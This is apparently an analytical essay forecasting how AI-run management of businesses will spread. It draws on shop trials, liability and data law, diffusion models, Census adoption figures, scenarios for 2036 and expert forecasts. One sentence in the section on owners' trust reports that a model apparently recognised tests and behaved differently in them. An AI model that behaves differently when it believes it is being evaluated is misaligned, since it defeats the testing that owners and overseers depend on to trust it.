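Much of what a manager knows is not written down. According to a post quoted by Willison (2026), an AI agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Any barista could have prevented the order if Mona had asked.

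Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) gives a rough measure of the problem. It tested AI models on ten programming tasks from companies' private code, where the solutions aren't on the internet and each company has its own rules. The best model succeeded in about 31 of 80 attempts (38.8%). The test is small, and some failures may reflect difficult programming rather than unfamiliar rules. Still, a programmer can at least read the code, while a new shop manager needs to know things that aren't written down, such as which supplier always delivers late.

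AI could reduce this obstacle by asking staff questions and writing down the answers. Those notes would outlast any one manager, which matters because the Indian mills often dropped practices when a plant manager left. But the notes help only if the agent consults them, and Luna forgot a rule it had written. Staff may also withhold what they know if that knowledge is the main reason the firm still needs them.

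### Who is responsible?

An academic at KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning at the Stockholm café, InternetUA reports. For now, it would usually be the company and the people who run it. Andon Labs itself employs the workers at Andon Market, so their pay doesn't depend on an AI's judgement.

The trials include several near misses. Claudius offered a staff member $10 an hour to guard its fridge, well below California's minimum wage. It and its chief executive also nearly agreed to a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in the future, which a 1958 American law forbids. Humans stopped both. A better model would probably know these laws, and an AI that checks every contract could break fewer rules than a busy shop owner.

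Better legal knowledge would not settle who is liable, though. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Directors must also oversee the company with reasonable care, and a board that left everything to software would struggle to show that it had done so. These rules don't prevent AI from running units of a company, since boards already delegate most decisions, but a person has to be willing to take responsibility for those units.

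The cost of human review depends on how many decisions the person checks. Andon Market's AI makes dozens of decisions a day. Reviewing 40 of them at five minutes each would take more than three hours, which is a part-time manager's job, while reviewing only the two riskiest would take ten minutes. As AI builds up a track record, insurers may cover more decisions without review. A few expensive accidents could lead them to require more review instead, particularly if many firms use the same model and it makes the same mistake in all of them.

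### Employment and data law

European Union law already limits how far AI can manage people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines. A newer directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, requires that a human make any decision to dismiss platform workers, such as delivery riders.

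These rules don't stop firms from using AI to prepare such decisions. The café in Stockholm passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Lichtenberg. But data law can slow technology down indirectly. Demirer cites his cloud computing research with colleagues, which found that European firms' use of IT fell by 20% relative to American firms after the GDPR. He adds that regulation has delayed most new AI product features in Europe.

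The 20% figure may overstate the harm, because some of the lost computing was probably storage of data that firms didn't need. It would also include the effects of anything else that changed for European firms at the same time. A full 20% fall would reduce adoption from 40% to 32%. AI use in the European Union grew by about 6 percentage points a year between 2023 and 2025, and at that pace firms would make up the difference in about 16 months. So if the law only delays adoption, it has a modest effect on a ten-year forecast, but if it permanently rules out some uses, it lowers the saturation level.

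AI can do much of the paperwork that makes such laws expensive to follow, which should help small firms most. But it can't remove a requirement that a human make the decision. Lawmakers could relax these requirements if AI decisions proved fairer than human ones, but they could equally extend them as AI manages more workers. The platform directive came after delivery apps had spread, which suggests the rules may tighten as AI-driven management becomes more visible.

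### Owners' trust

An owner who lets AI run her shop has to trust it with her bank account. In a 2023 survey that Demirer cites, between 16% and 35% of people in the United States and five European countries were willing to trust AI systems. The survey only loosely predicts what owners will do, because it covered the general public and people often use technology they say they don't trust. A more relevant finding is that startup founders differ in how willing they are to delegate to AI, regardless of what they think it can do.

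Trust has grown quickly among the people who run the trials. In 2025 Anthropic didn't let Claudius make payments, so that it would have to check with a human before buying anything. A year later, Andon Labs was giving agents debit cards and bank accounts. Ordinary owners may follow as they see neighbours' AI-run units do well, much as the Indian mill owners accepted maintenance after trying it on a few machines. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson suggested companies run an AI "shadow copy" alongside the real business to see where the AI fails. This would let owners build trust without risking much money.

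Rare disasters are a harder obstacle. Many owners would be worse off with an agent that orders stock perfectly for a year and then bills strangers for thousands of dollars than with a mediocre manager. Testing can't fully reassure them if models recognise tests and behave differently in them, as Claude Fable 5.2 apparently did. Owners will probably trust AI sooner with decisions where the possible loss is naturally limited, such as a weekly bread order, than with hiring or signing contracts.

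### Physical equipment

AI managers also depend on equipment they can't operate. Petersson joked that he had yet to find a coffee maker that software could control. The trials have so far avoided this problem by having people do the physical work on the AI's instructions. Many offices would need no new equipment.

The arrangement works less well when the AI has to observe the workplace itself. In photographs of the shop floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked an assistant to remove it. Better vision models will correct such errors, but a factory whose machines lack sensors would still have to buy sensors or have someone write down the readings.

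Equipment that firms must buy and install tends to take years to spread. Demirer notes that American retailers adopted barcode scanners four to six years before European ones, although the scanners were available to both. Self-driving taxis were in commercial service in the United States by 2020, but Germany authorised them only in 2025, a delay due more to regulation than to technology. AI could speed up planning and installation, and cheaper robots would also help. But an owner with a working oven has little reason to replace it with one that an AI can control, especially if an employee is already there to operate it.

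## How can this evidence be turned into a forecast?

Diffusion models turn a list of obstacles into a dated forecast by reducing the obstacles to a few numbers: when a technology starts to spread, how fast it spreads and the level at which adoption stops rising. The main models differ in how they explain why firms don't all adopt at once. Firms may be learning about the technology from one another, they may be hearing about it from suppliers and the press, or they may already know all about it and be waiting until it is profitable.

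### Learning from other firms

The simplest model gives the logistic curve, the usual version of the S-shape:

yearly growth in F = r × F × (1 − F/K)

F is the share of firms using the technology, K is the saturation level, or ceiling, and r is the slope, which sets the speed. Adoption grows fastest halfway to the ceiling, when there are many users to learn from and many non-users left.

The curve became a standard tool after *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted it to American farmers' use of hybrid seed. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) points out that Griliches gave no theoretical reason for choosing it. Edwin Mansfield, who studied industrial machinery, offered one in 1961. He proposed that firms learn about a technology through chance contact with users, much as people catch a cold.

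*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) gives an economic cause for each number in the corn study. The start date depended on when seed producers bred a variety for the area. Producers went to the biggest markets first, so parts of Iowa reached 10% in 1936 and parts of Alabama only after 1948. The slope depended on profit. Hybrids raised yields by 15% to 20% almost everywhere, which added more bushels on good land, so farmers there switched faster. The ceiling was near 100% in most of the Corn Belt but only 30% to 60% in the dry west of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where hybrid seed wasn't profitable on the poorer land.

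Adoption curves for AI-driven management could vary just as much. Chatbots became available to most industries at about the same time, but suppliers may build AI that can manage an online shop years before they build AI that can manage a bakery.

### Hearing from outside

Frank Bass added a second route to adoption in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tested the model on 11 household products. In his version, a firm that hasn't yet adopted has this chance of doing so in a given year:

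chance of adopting = p + q × F

F is now the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The coefficient p covers outside influences such as advertising, and q covers imitation. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn note in *The Bass Model* that adoption takes longer to get going when p is low. According to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, p averages between 0.0007 and 0.03 and q between 0.38 and 0.53.

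The forecast depends heavily on where p falls in that range. The time to reach half of eventual adopters is ln(2 + q/p) ÷ (p + q). If q is 0.5, this is about 12 years when p is 0.001 and five and a half years when p is 0.03.

An AI adviser is an outside influence because it can teach a baker about preventive maintenance even if the baker knows no one who does it. This could help most where imitation is weak, as it was among the Indian mills. But p is the chance that an owner adopts a practice, so it stays low if most owners hear about the practice and ignore it.

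### Waiting until it pays

David's own work began with the horse-drawn reaper, a harvesting machine that American farmers adopted before the Civil War. Farmers with a lot of wheat bought it first. In his account, the others already knew about it, but it would have lost them money until labour became more expensive relative to the machine or the machine improved.

Such threshold models assume that a firm adopts once the technology is worth its cost to that particular firm. Suppose that what matters is size, and that the break-even size falls each year. One convenient version is:

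share using = 1 ÷ (1 + (break-even size ÷ median size)^g)

The exponent g is larger when firms are more alike, because the break-even size then falls to their size at about the same time. If g = 1 and the break-even size is three times the size of the median firm, 25% of firms use the technology. If the break-even size then falls by 40% a year, 36% use it a year later, and the share follows a logistic curve. The curve's slope is g multiplied by the continuous rate at which the break-even size falls, here about 0.5 a year.

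Firm size can't fully explain chatbot adoption, since American firms with two employees are about as likely to use AI as firms with 30. Size should matter more for software that needs access to the payroll and stock systems, because that software costs more to set up.

Expected price cuts also delay adoption in these models. A firm should buy now only if a year's benefit exceeds a year's interest on the price plus the price drop it expects that year. By this rule, the gift shop that expected a sharp fall in set-up costs was right to wait.

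Leaving out this kind of waiting can make a forecast much less accurate. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) tested several models on data from after the period used to fit them. The Bass model's forecasts were off by 47% on average, because adoption was still at an early stage. The error was 43% for a model in which households chose only between buying now and not buying, and 16% for one in which they could also plan to buy later. Forecasting the spread of AI-driven management this way would require data on individual firms' costs and expectations, which nobody has collected.

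David also describes an evolutionary version, in which no firm switches technology. Firms with the better technology have lower costs, earn more and reinvest the profits, so they outgrow the rest. Their share of output again follows a logistic curve, with a slope that depends on how much faster they grow.

All of these explanations can produce the same curve in national data, so a good fit doesn't show which one is true. The difference matters for policy because publicity speeds up adoption if firms don't know about the technology, but does nothing if they are waiting for the price to fall.

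| Number in the model | What it stands for in AI-driven management |
|---|---|
| Start date | When someone first sells AI that can manage this kind of business |
| Ceiling (K) | Firms for which it would never pay or where the law forbids it, which are obstacles but not frictions |
| Imitation (r or q) | How easily owners can see that AI is working for others |
| Outside influence (p) | Ignorance and doubt that suppliers, the press or an AI adviser can overcome |
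| Fall in the threshold | The cost of software and complementary investment |
| Similarity of firms (g) | Differences in size, records and management quality |

*Toward a new AI winter* (2026) found only a handful of such models fitted to AI, including an imitation model based on more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

### Fitting a curve to the Census figures

The Census Bureau's figures are good enough for a simple fit if it uses only readings taken with the same question wording. In Kent Applied's table, 17.3% of American employers used AI in the two weeks to November 16, 2025, and 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. In the Bureau's own summary, Grundy and Breaux report a range of 17% to 20% between December and early May, which supports the table.

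On a logistic curve, the logarithm of F ÷ (K − F) rises by the same amount every year, and that amount is the slope. If every firm will eventually use AI, K is 100% and the calculation goes as follows:

1. In November 2025, the ratio of users to non-users was 17.3 ÷ 82.7 = 0.209, and its logarithm is −1.56.
2. In October 2026, it was 24.6 ÷ 75.4 = 0.326, and its logarithm is −1.12.
3. The logarithm rose by 0.444 in 46 weeks, or 0.88 years, so the slope is about 0.50 a year.
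4. At 50% of firms, the logarithm is 0. The curve gets there after another 1.12 ÷ 0.50 = 2.2 years, around the end of 2028.
5. At 90% of firms, the logarithm is 2.20. The curve gets there after 6.6 years, in the spring of 2033.

A line through all 24 readings also has a slope of 0.50. EIG, an American policy institute, reports that in older data, which used the Bureau's narrower wording, the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. That implies a similar slope of 0.49. On Griliches's scale, a share with a slope of 0.5 takes eight years to go from 12% to 88%, and one with a slope of 1.0 takes four.

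Now suppose that AI will never be of use to half of all firms. K is then 50%, and the same two readings give a slope of 0.69. The curve would already be at its steepest, and would come close to its ceiling by the start of 2030. The table adds two more ceilings:

| Assumed ceiling | Slope | April 2026 (actual: 19.8%) | October 2027 | End of 2031 | Reaches 90% of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
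| 100% | 0.50 | 20.6% | 35% | 82% | Spring 2033 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 20.6% | 34% | 67% | Start of 2032 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 20.7% | 33% | 49% | Start of 2030 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 21.2% | 28% | 30% | Spring 2027 |

In April 2026, the curves for ceilings of 50% and 100% differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. That is far less than the noise in a single reading, so the survey can't show which curve is right. The gap will still be only about two points in October 2027, but it will reach 33 points by the end of 2031.

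All four curves are too high in April because adoption sped up during the year. With a 100% ceiling, the slope was 0.39 before mid-April and 0.61 afterward. Half of firms will use AI by the summer of 2028 if the faster pace continues, or by the summer of 2029 if the slower pace returns. The acceleration is also some evidence against the 30% ceiling, under which growth should have been slowing by then.

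### Why early data reveal so little about the ceiling

This problem affects S-curves in general. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate and almost none about what will eventually stop the growth. In one example, two epidemics spread through separate populations, each made up of a small group and a large one. The case numbers match for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the large groups differ in ways that the early cases don't reveal.

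AI could easily follow the same pattern. The firms using it so far are better managed than average, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what a family-run wholesaler with paper records will do.

Letting software choose the ceiling makes the forecast worse, because its estimates tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, warns that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* found that, under realistic conditions, fitting a Bass curve can put the ceiling 20% too low and imitation 30% too high. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling tend to settle at about twice the current level. For AI that would be 50% of firms, so a fitted ceiling near 50% may reflect this tendency rather than a real limit. Sandberg and colleagues suggest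 treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to stop abruptly.

The ceiling is better set using other information, such as the survey of long-term intentions that Lilien and colleagues recommend. Most American firms that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to them, which would put the ceiling well below 100% if they are right and won't change their minds. But improvements in a technology can raise its ceiling, as Griliches expected better hybrids to do for corn, and AI is improving much faster than corn did. A ceiling of 75% to 100% for any use of AI seems more likely than 50%, since a firm that never buys an AI product may still get AI features in its accounting software.

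Knowing the slope from other sources also helps in estimating the ceiling. In a simulation by Sandberg and colleagues with a true ceiling of 1.0, the average estimate from five early readings was 0.88 when the slope was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The Census data give a slope of 0.50 if the ceiling is 100%, which is within the usual range for imitation, and 0.69 if the ceiling is 50%, which is above that range. This is slight evidence for the higher ceiling.

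### From using AI to managing with it

A forecast of AI use is only the first part of a forecast of AI-driven management. A firm also has to use AI for managing, and then reorganise around it so that its routines depend on the AI. The shares multiply:

jobs in reorganised firms = share in firms that use AI × share of those in firms that manage with it × share of those in firms that have reorganised around it

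Each share has to apply only to firms that passed the previous stage. If firms that manage with AI are keener to reorganise than other AI users, a figure for all AI users will be too low for the last stage.

Counting jobs instead of firms gives a result closer to the share of work that matters for takeoff. Firms that use AI now employ roughly 44% of American workers. In the Census data behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 45% of firms using AI used it for strategy and business development, and 15% had built new workflows. Multiplying these three shares gives about 3% of jobs today. This estimate is very rough, partly because many of the new workflows must have been for something other than management, such as marketing.

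The stages also take time. Established firms have needed about four to ten years to see a clear gain from reorganising. Suppose that every firm starts to reorganise as soon as it first uses AI, which is far too optimistic. If reorganising takes ten years, a firm must be using AI by the end of 2026 to finish by the end of 2036. About 27% of firms will be, whether the ceiling is 50% or 100%. If it takes four years, firms have until the end of 2032 to start, and the share rises to 49% with the lower ceiling or 88% with the higher one. The ceiling therefore matters little unless firms can reorganise quickly.

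Use inside a single firm may not rise smoothly either. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) analysed 18 months of data from a large American company that gave an AI document tool to 1,200 staff. Weekly users dipped and then recovered as the company turned the tool from a separate chatbot into part of its normal workflow and then into an agent. Logistic and Bass curves fitted this badly, with typical errors more than four times those of the paper's own model, which allows for a dip. However, this is only one company, and a model that allows for a dip will naturally fit this data better.

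### Three scenarios for 2036

The scenarios all describe the American economy at the end of 2036, and most of their inputs are assumptions. Each starts by assuming that 85% of jobs will be in firms that use AI. The curves with ceilings of 50% and 100% imply that between 50% and 98% of firms will be using AI by then, and the share of jobs in those firms is higher than the share of firms because large firms use AI more.

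In the first scenario, AI supplies only know-how. Managers ask it for advice but still do the managing. Because advice is easy to get, the scenario assumes that 60% of jobs in AI-using firms are in firms that manage with AI. The closest evidence for the last stage, reorganisation, comes from the Indian mills, where the control plants got little beyond advice and adopted about 17% of the practices they lacked. The scenario therefore assumes that 17% reorganise.

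In the second scenario, AI also does much of the managing, including the follow-up that busy owners neglect. This scenario assumes 50% for the last stage because the treated plants, which also got hands-on help, adopted about half of the practices they lacked. It also raises the share that manage with AI to 70%. Both mill figures may be too high for ordinary firms, because only willing mills took part. They also measure practices within plants, while the model uses a share of firms.

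The third scenario treats existing firms as the first scenario does and adds new firms that AI manages from the start. It assumes that these new firms displace 2% of the remaining jobs each year, roughly the share that new firms of all kinds might displace at past rates of turnover.

| Scenario | Uses AI (assumed) | Manages with it (assumed) | Has reorganised (assumed) | Share of jobs at the end of 2036 |
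|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplies know-how | 85% | 60% | 17% | 9% |
| AI also manages | 85% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| AI-managed entrants | As in the first row, for existing firms | As in the first row | As in the first row | 25% |

The entrants' scenario is generous because it assumes AI will manage nearly every new firm from the start of 2027. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms are more likely to use AI, but using AI is very different from being managed by it.

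The evolutionary model gives a lower figure. If AI-managed firms had 1% of jobs today, which is surely too high, and grew 30% faster than their rivals every year, they would have 12% by the end of 2036. But if entrants displaced 5% of the remaining jobs each year, the share in the third scenario would be 45%.

None of the scenarios allows for firms reorganising and later reverting. If firms in the second scenario reorganised an average of five years before the end date and then reverted at the Indian mills' rate of about 6% a year, that scenario's figure would fall from 30% to 22%.

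### Which assumption matters most

The result depends most on the share of firms that reorganise. The next table shows the effect of changing one input of the second scenario at a time, with the others held fixed. The ranges tested for the inputs are also assumptions.

| Input | Low and high values | Resulting share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in firms that use AI | 70% to 98% | 25% to 34% |
| Share of those in firms that manage with it | 40% to 90% | 17% to 38% |
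| Share of those in firms that have reorganised | 17% to 80% | 10% to 48% |

When a model multiplies its inputs, the input with the largest ratio between its high and low values adds the most uncertainty to the forecast. That ratio is 1.4 for AI use and almost 5 for reorganisation. AI use is the best measured input, but nobody regularly counts the firms that have reorganised around AI. Even one careful survey of reorganisation could therefore improve the forecast a good deal, while a better curve for AI use would improve it very little.

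The result is 5% of jobs if every input takes its low value and 71% if every input takes its high value. Neither is likely if the inputs vary independently. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes a better way to combine the inputs, which is to give each parameter a probability distribution and carry the uncertainty through to the adoption path. In a simple version, each of the three inputs is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others. The average result is then 26% of jobs, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

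The inputs probably aren't independent, though. A model that owners trust with the payroll would raise both the share of firms that manage with AI and the share that reorganise, and a few expensive accidents could lower both. So extreme results are more likely than this calculation implies.

### How the scenarios compare with past technologies

AI is spreading quickly, judging only by the slope of its use. The electrification of American factories between 1900 and 1929 had a slope of about 0.12, a quarter of the slope for American AI use. AI use among firms in the European Union had a slope of 0.53 between 2023 and 2025, close to the American slope.

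AI-driven management spreads more slowly in the scenarios. In the know-how scenario, it goes from 3% of jobs in 2026 to 9% in 2036. That implies a slope of 0.11, almost the same as when American factories switched to electric power. In the second scenario, it reaches 30% by 2036, which implies a slope of 0.26, or about twice as fast. Neither pace looks unreasonable, though firms adopting AI don't have to wait for power stations to be built, as factories did.

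International data show longer delays. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average. Newer technologies arrived sooner. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and found that the average lag fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

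Counting 15 years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives 2037, and it is mostly a coincidence that this is close to the scenarios' end date. The lag measures how late a technology arrives in a country, which is a poor guide to how long it then takes to reach most firms there. By this measure, AI has almost no lag in rich countries, since firms could use ChatGPT within days of its release. The average also includes many poor countries, and 2022 is an arbitrary starting point because businesses had been using older kinds of AI for years.

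How intensively a technology is used after it arrives is more relevant, and the record is less encouraging. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do, though the gap has been closing for technologies invented since 2000. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the spread of technologies doesn't follow a logistic curve once intensity of use is included. They also found that largely the same countries lead in one technology after another, so the present leaders in AI use will probably lead in AI-driven management too.

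Computing is a closer comparison than steamships. Cloud computing took up to two decades to reach more than 80% of British firms, and computers alone did not help American police departments solve more crimes. If AI-driven management follows these examples, widespread use in the 2030s is plausible, but firms could have the software for years before it changes how they run.

The comparison with past technologies could be wrong in either direction. If AI does most of the reorganising itself, past delays will be a poor guide. The comparison may also be too favourable because, as Lilien and colleagues warn, the historical record consists mostly of innovations that succeeded, since hardly anyone collects data on failures. AI advice for managers has already found a market, but AI-run units haven't, so a forecast for them should include some chance that they never will.

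## What do executives and expert forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

The scenarios for 2036 rest largely on assumptions, so other people's forecasts are a useful check on them. Executives expect AI to make a modest difference to their firms over the next three years, and most economists expect growth to stay near its recent trend. Firms have predicted their own use of AI six months ahead to within about one percentage point, on average. Experts have more often been too cautious, at least about how capable AI would become. None of the forecasts covers AI-driven management.

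### What executives expect over three years

In the four-country survey of executives, 69% said their firm already used AI, and 75% expected it to be doing so within three years. The 75% forecast looks low, since the share in Britain had risen by ten points in less than a year.

Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives how AI would change employment and sales per employee over the next three years. Executives chose one of five answers: a rise of more than 5%, a smaller rise, no effect, a smaller fall, or a fall of more than 5%. To calculate an average, the researchers counted each change of more than 5% as 7.5% and each smaller change as 2.5%.

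Of the executives, 12% expected a large gain in productivity, 25% a small one and 60% no effect. If a large gain counts as 7.5% and a small one as 2.5%, the average expected gain is 1.5%, or 1.4% after including the few who expected a loss. For employment, 63% expected no effect, and the average forecast was a fall of 0.7%. American executives expected larger changes on average, with productivity rising 2.3% and employment falling 1.2%.

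The values of 7.5% and 2.5% limit what the survey can show. If the executives who expected a large gain had 20% in mind, the average would be about 3%. Even if every executive had chosen the top answer, the average would have been only 7.5%. The 1.4% average is therefore weak evidence against a transformation, although the 60% of executives who expected no effect are stronger evidence.

About 3,000 American workers answered the same questions in December 2025. They expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% and productivity by 0.9%. Their employment forecast was 1.7 percentage points higher than that of American executives. Executives know their hiring plans but may repeat what investors like to hear. Workers have reason to hope their jobs are safe and may not anticipate cuts. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought about two-thirds of the reduction would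 come from hiring fewer people.

Executives on these panels have predicted their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead fairly well, which is reassuring. But we may never know clearly how accurate the 1.4% forecast is, because nobody can observe what a firm's sales would have been without AI.

The answers also change with the date and the question. In less than a year, the fall in employment that British executives forecast grew from 0.8% to 1.4%. The American finance chiefs whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.8% to 3.0% in 2026 alone, about as much as the American executives here expected over three years. The Bank of Canada paper *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (2026) found that Canadian firms expected slightly more capital spending and small net job losses over three years.

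### How well firms predict their own use of AI

The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they use AI now and whether they expect to within six months, so their expectations can be compared with the use they later report. The comparison is valid only between surveys that word the question the same way, and the Bureau changed the wording in November 2025.

| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected within six months | Actual | Error |
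|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Older wording* | | | | |
| Autumn 2023 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 5.4% (February 2024) | 1.1 points too high |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% (autumn 2024) | 0.9 points too high |
| Start of 2025 | Not given | About 9% | About 9% (end of June 2025) | Close to zero |
| *Newer wording* | | | | |
| Late 2025 | About 18% | 20% to 21% | Just over 21% (spring 2026) | Up to 1 point too low |
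| Late April 2026 | About 20% | At most 23% | 25.0% (November 1, 2026) | At least 2 points too low |

The 2023 expectation comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), and the February 2024 expectation comes from Fortune (2024). The Federal Reserve (2026) reports the match in June 2025. It also reports that use rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year before the wording changed, which implies that use was about 5.7% in autumn 2024. TechInformed gives the result for spring 2026. For the last row, Grundy and Breaux report that in surveys ending on May 3, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months.

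Firms' forecasts missed by about one percentage point on average across the five dates. Recently they have been much more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by about 3 points in the fourth row and 5 in the last. In February 2024, though, a forecast of no change would have been closer.

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels tested the same survey industry by industry for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. They found an average error of less than 2 percentage points, though the error varied widely between industries. Some of that error is probably sampling noise, because EIG puts the standard error of a single industry's figure at 1 to 3 points.

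Highfill and Samuels describe a learning curve in which adoption at first fell short of expectations, then briefly exceeded them, and recently came close to them. The November figure suggests that firms have started to underestimate adoption again. The October wording change had too little effect to explain this.

The question about expected use has been most useful for predicting turning points. EIG found that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the beginning of 2025. A forecaster tracking expected use would have had about six months' warning.

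The total can be correct even when individual firms are wrong about their own plans, because their errors can cancel out. For example, one bakery may plan to use AI and never do so, while another starts without having planned to. It is also much easier for a firm to plan to use AI for something than to predict a reorganisation. Highfill and Samuels compared early adopters' reasons for using AI in 2016–2018 with their industries' later results, and often found no clear link. For instance, industries that wanted to automate labour did not see a statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to growth.

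### What expert panels and forecasting platforms expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 339 experts. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a small prediction market on the same question, lists the experts' medians for earlier dates as 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2027. The market's own forecast was higher, with a median between 20% and 25% and a 20% chance that AI would assist with more than half of all work hours, but very few people had traded in it.

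The experts' forecast that AI would assist with 18% of working hours by 2030 may already be a little low. The survey the question refers to, by Bick and colleagues, found that Americans were using AI for 5.2% of their working hours by early 2026. Reaching 18% by 2030 would require a slope of about 0.3 on an S-curve, compared with 0.5 for the share of firms using AI. The experts therefore expected the share of hours to grow more slowly than the share of firms has. At a slope of 0.5, AI would assist with roughly 35% of hours by 2030.

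Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into one. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives these medians for the United States as of December 5, 2026, with the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles in brackets:

| Question | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI daily | 52% (38% to 65%) | 67% (50% to 79%) |
| Labour productivity, compared with 2025 | +15% (+8% to +26%) | +28% (+18% to +40%) |
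| Total employment, compared with 2025 | −1% (−6% to +3%) | −2% (−11% to +5%) |
| General managers, compared with 2025 | −3% (−14% to +5%) | −5% (−18% to +8%) |
| Fortune 500 companies with fewer than 5,000 staff | 46 (35 to 56) | 56 (41 to 74) |

Between 31 and 62 people forecast each question, and none of the questions has an answer yet. Daily use was 15% in May 2026, so reaching 52% by 2030 implies a slope of about 0.4. This fits the expert panel's forecast if AI helps daily users during about a third of their hours.

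The Metaculus forecasts are also compatible with the assumption that 85% of jobs will be in firms that use AI by the end of 2036, since many workers in such firms won't use it every day. They don't help estimate the share of firms that will have reorganised around AI, which matters more. Metaculus does have an estimate that 75% of business leaders will call their AI deployment "mature" in 2029, but it comes from only three forecasters, so it is very weak evidence.

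Estimates from economic models differ more than the panels' medians do. The OECD estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it, which would add up to 4% to 14% over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) assumes that AI will spread much as the commercial web and cloud computing did, and projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035. The executives' expected gain of 1.4% over three years is about 0.5% a year, near the bottom of the OECD's range.

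### Economists, AI experts and superforecasters

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to several groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in a tournament on world politics.

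Respondents forecast the American economy as they expected it to turn out, then again on the assumption that AI progress would be "rapid". In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The medians for yearly GDP growth were:

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
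| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' forecasts for the near future barely differ. Even the economists are slightly optimistic compared with government and private forecasters, who typically expect about 2.0% in the medium run. The AI experts' forecasts differ noticeably from the others only for the distant future, and mainly if progress is rapid.

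Forecasts varied more within each group than between groups. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual forecasts for the rapid scenario, growth in 2025–29 ranged from 1.2% at the 10th percentile to 6.4% at the 90th.

They also found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different views of how capable AI would affect the economy, rather than when it would arrive. Economists who expected little change often cited slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies. Better evidence on how fast firms reorganise could therefore narrow the disagreement more than another AI benchmark would.

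The sample is a weakness. Only 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and less often cited than those invited, although reweighting their responses by experience and region made little difference to most results.

### Forecasts that AI progress has overtaken

Most of these forecasts date from before the advances of autumn 2026. Economists in the survey gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, with no stated assumption about what AI would be able to do.

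Experts have tended to underestimate progress in AI capability, which suggests they would now expect more than they did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests. In the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) survey, conducted in August and September 2025, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2027. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. One unlikely event doesn't show that the 10% forecast was wrong, but it is consistent with experts underestimating AI progress.

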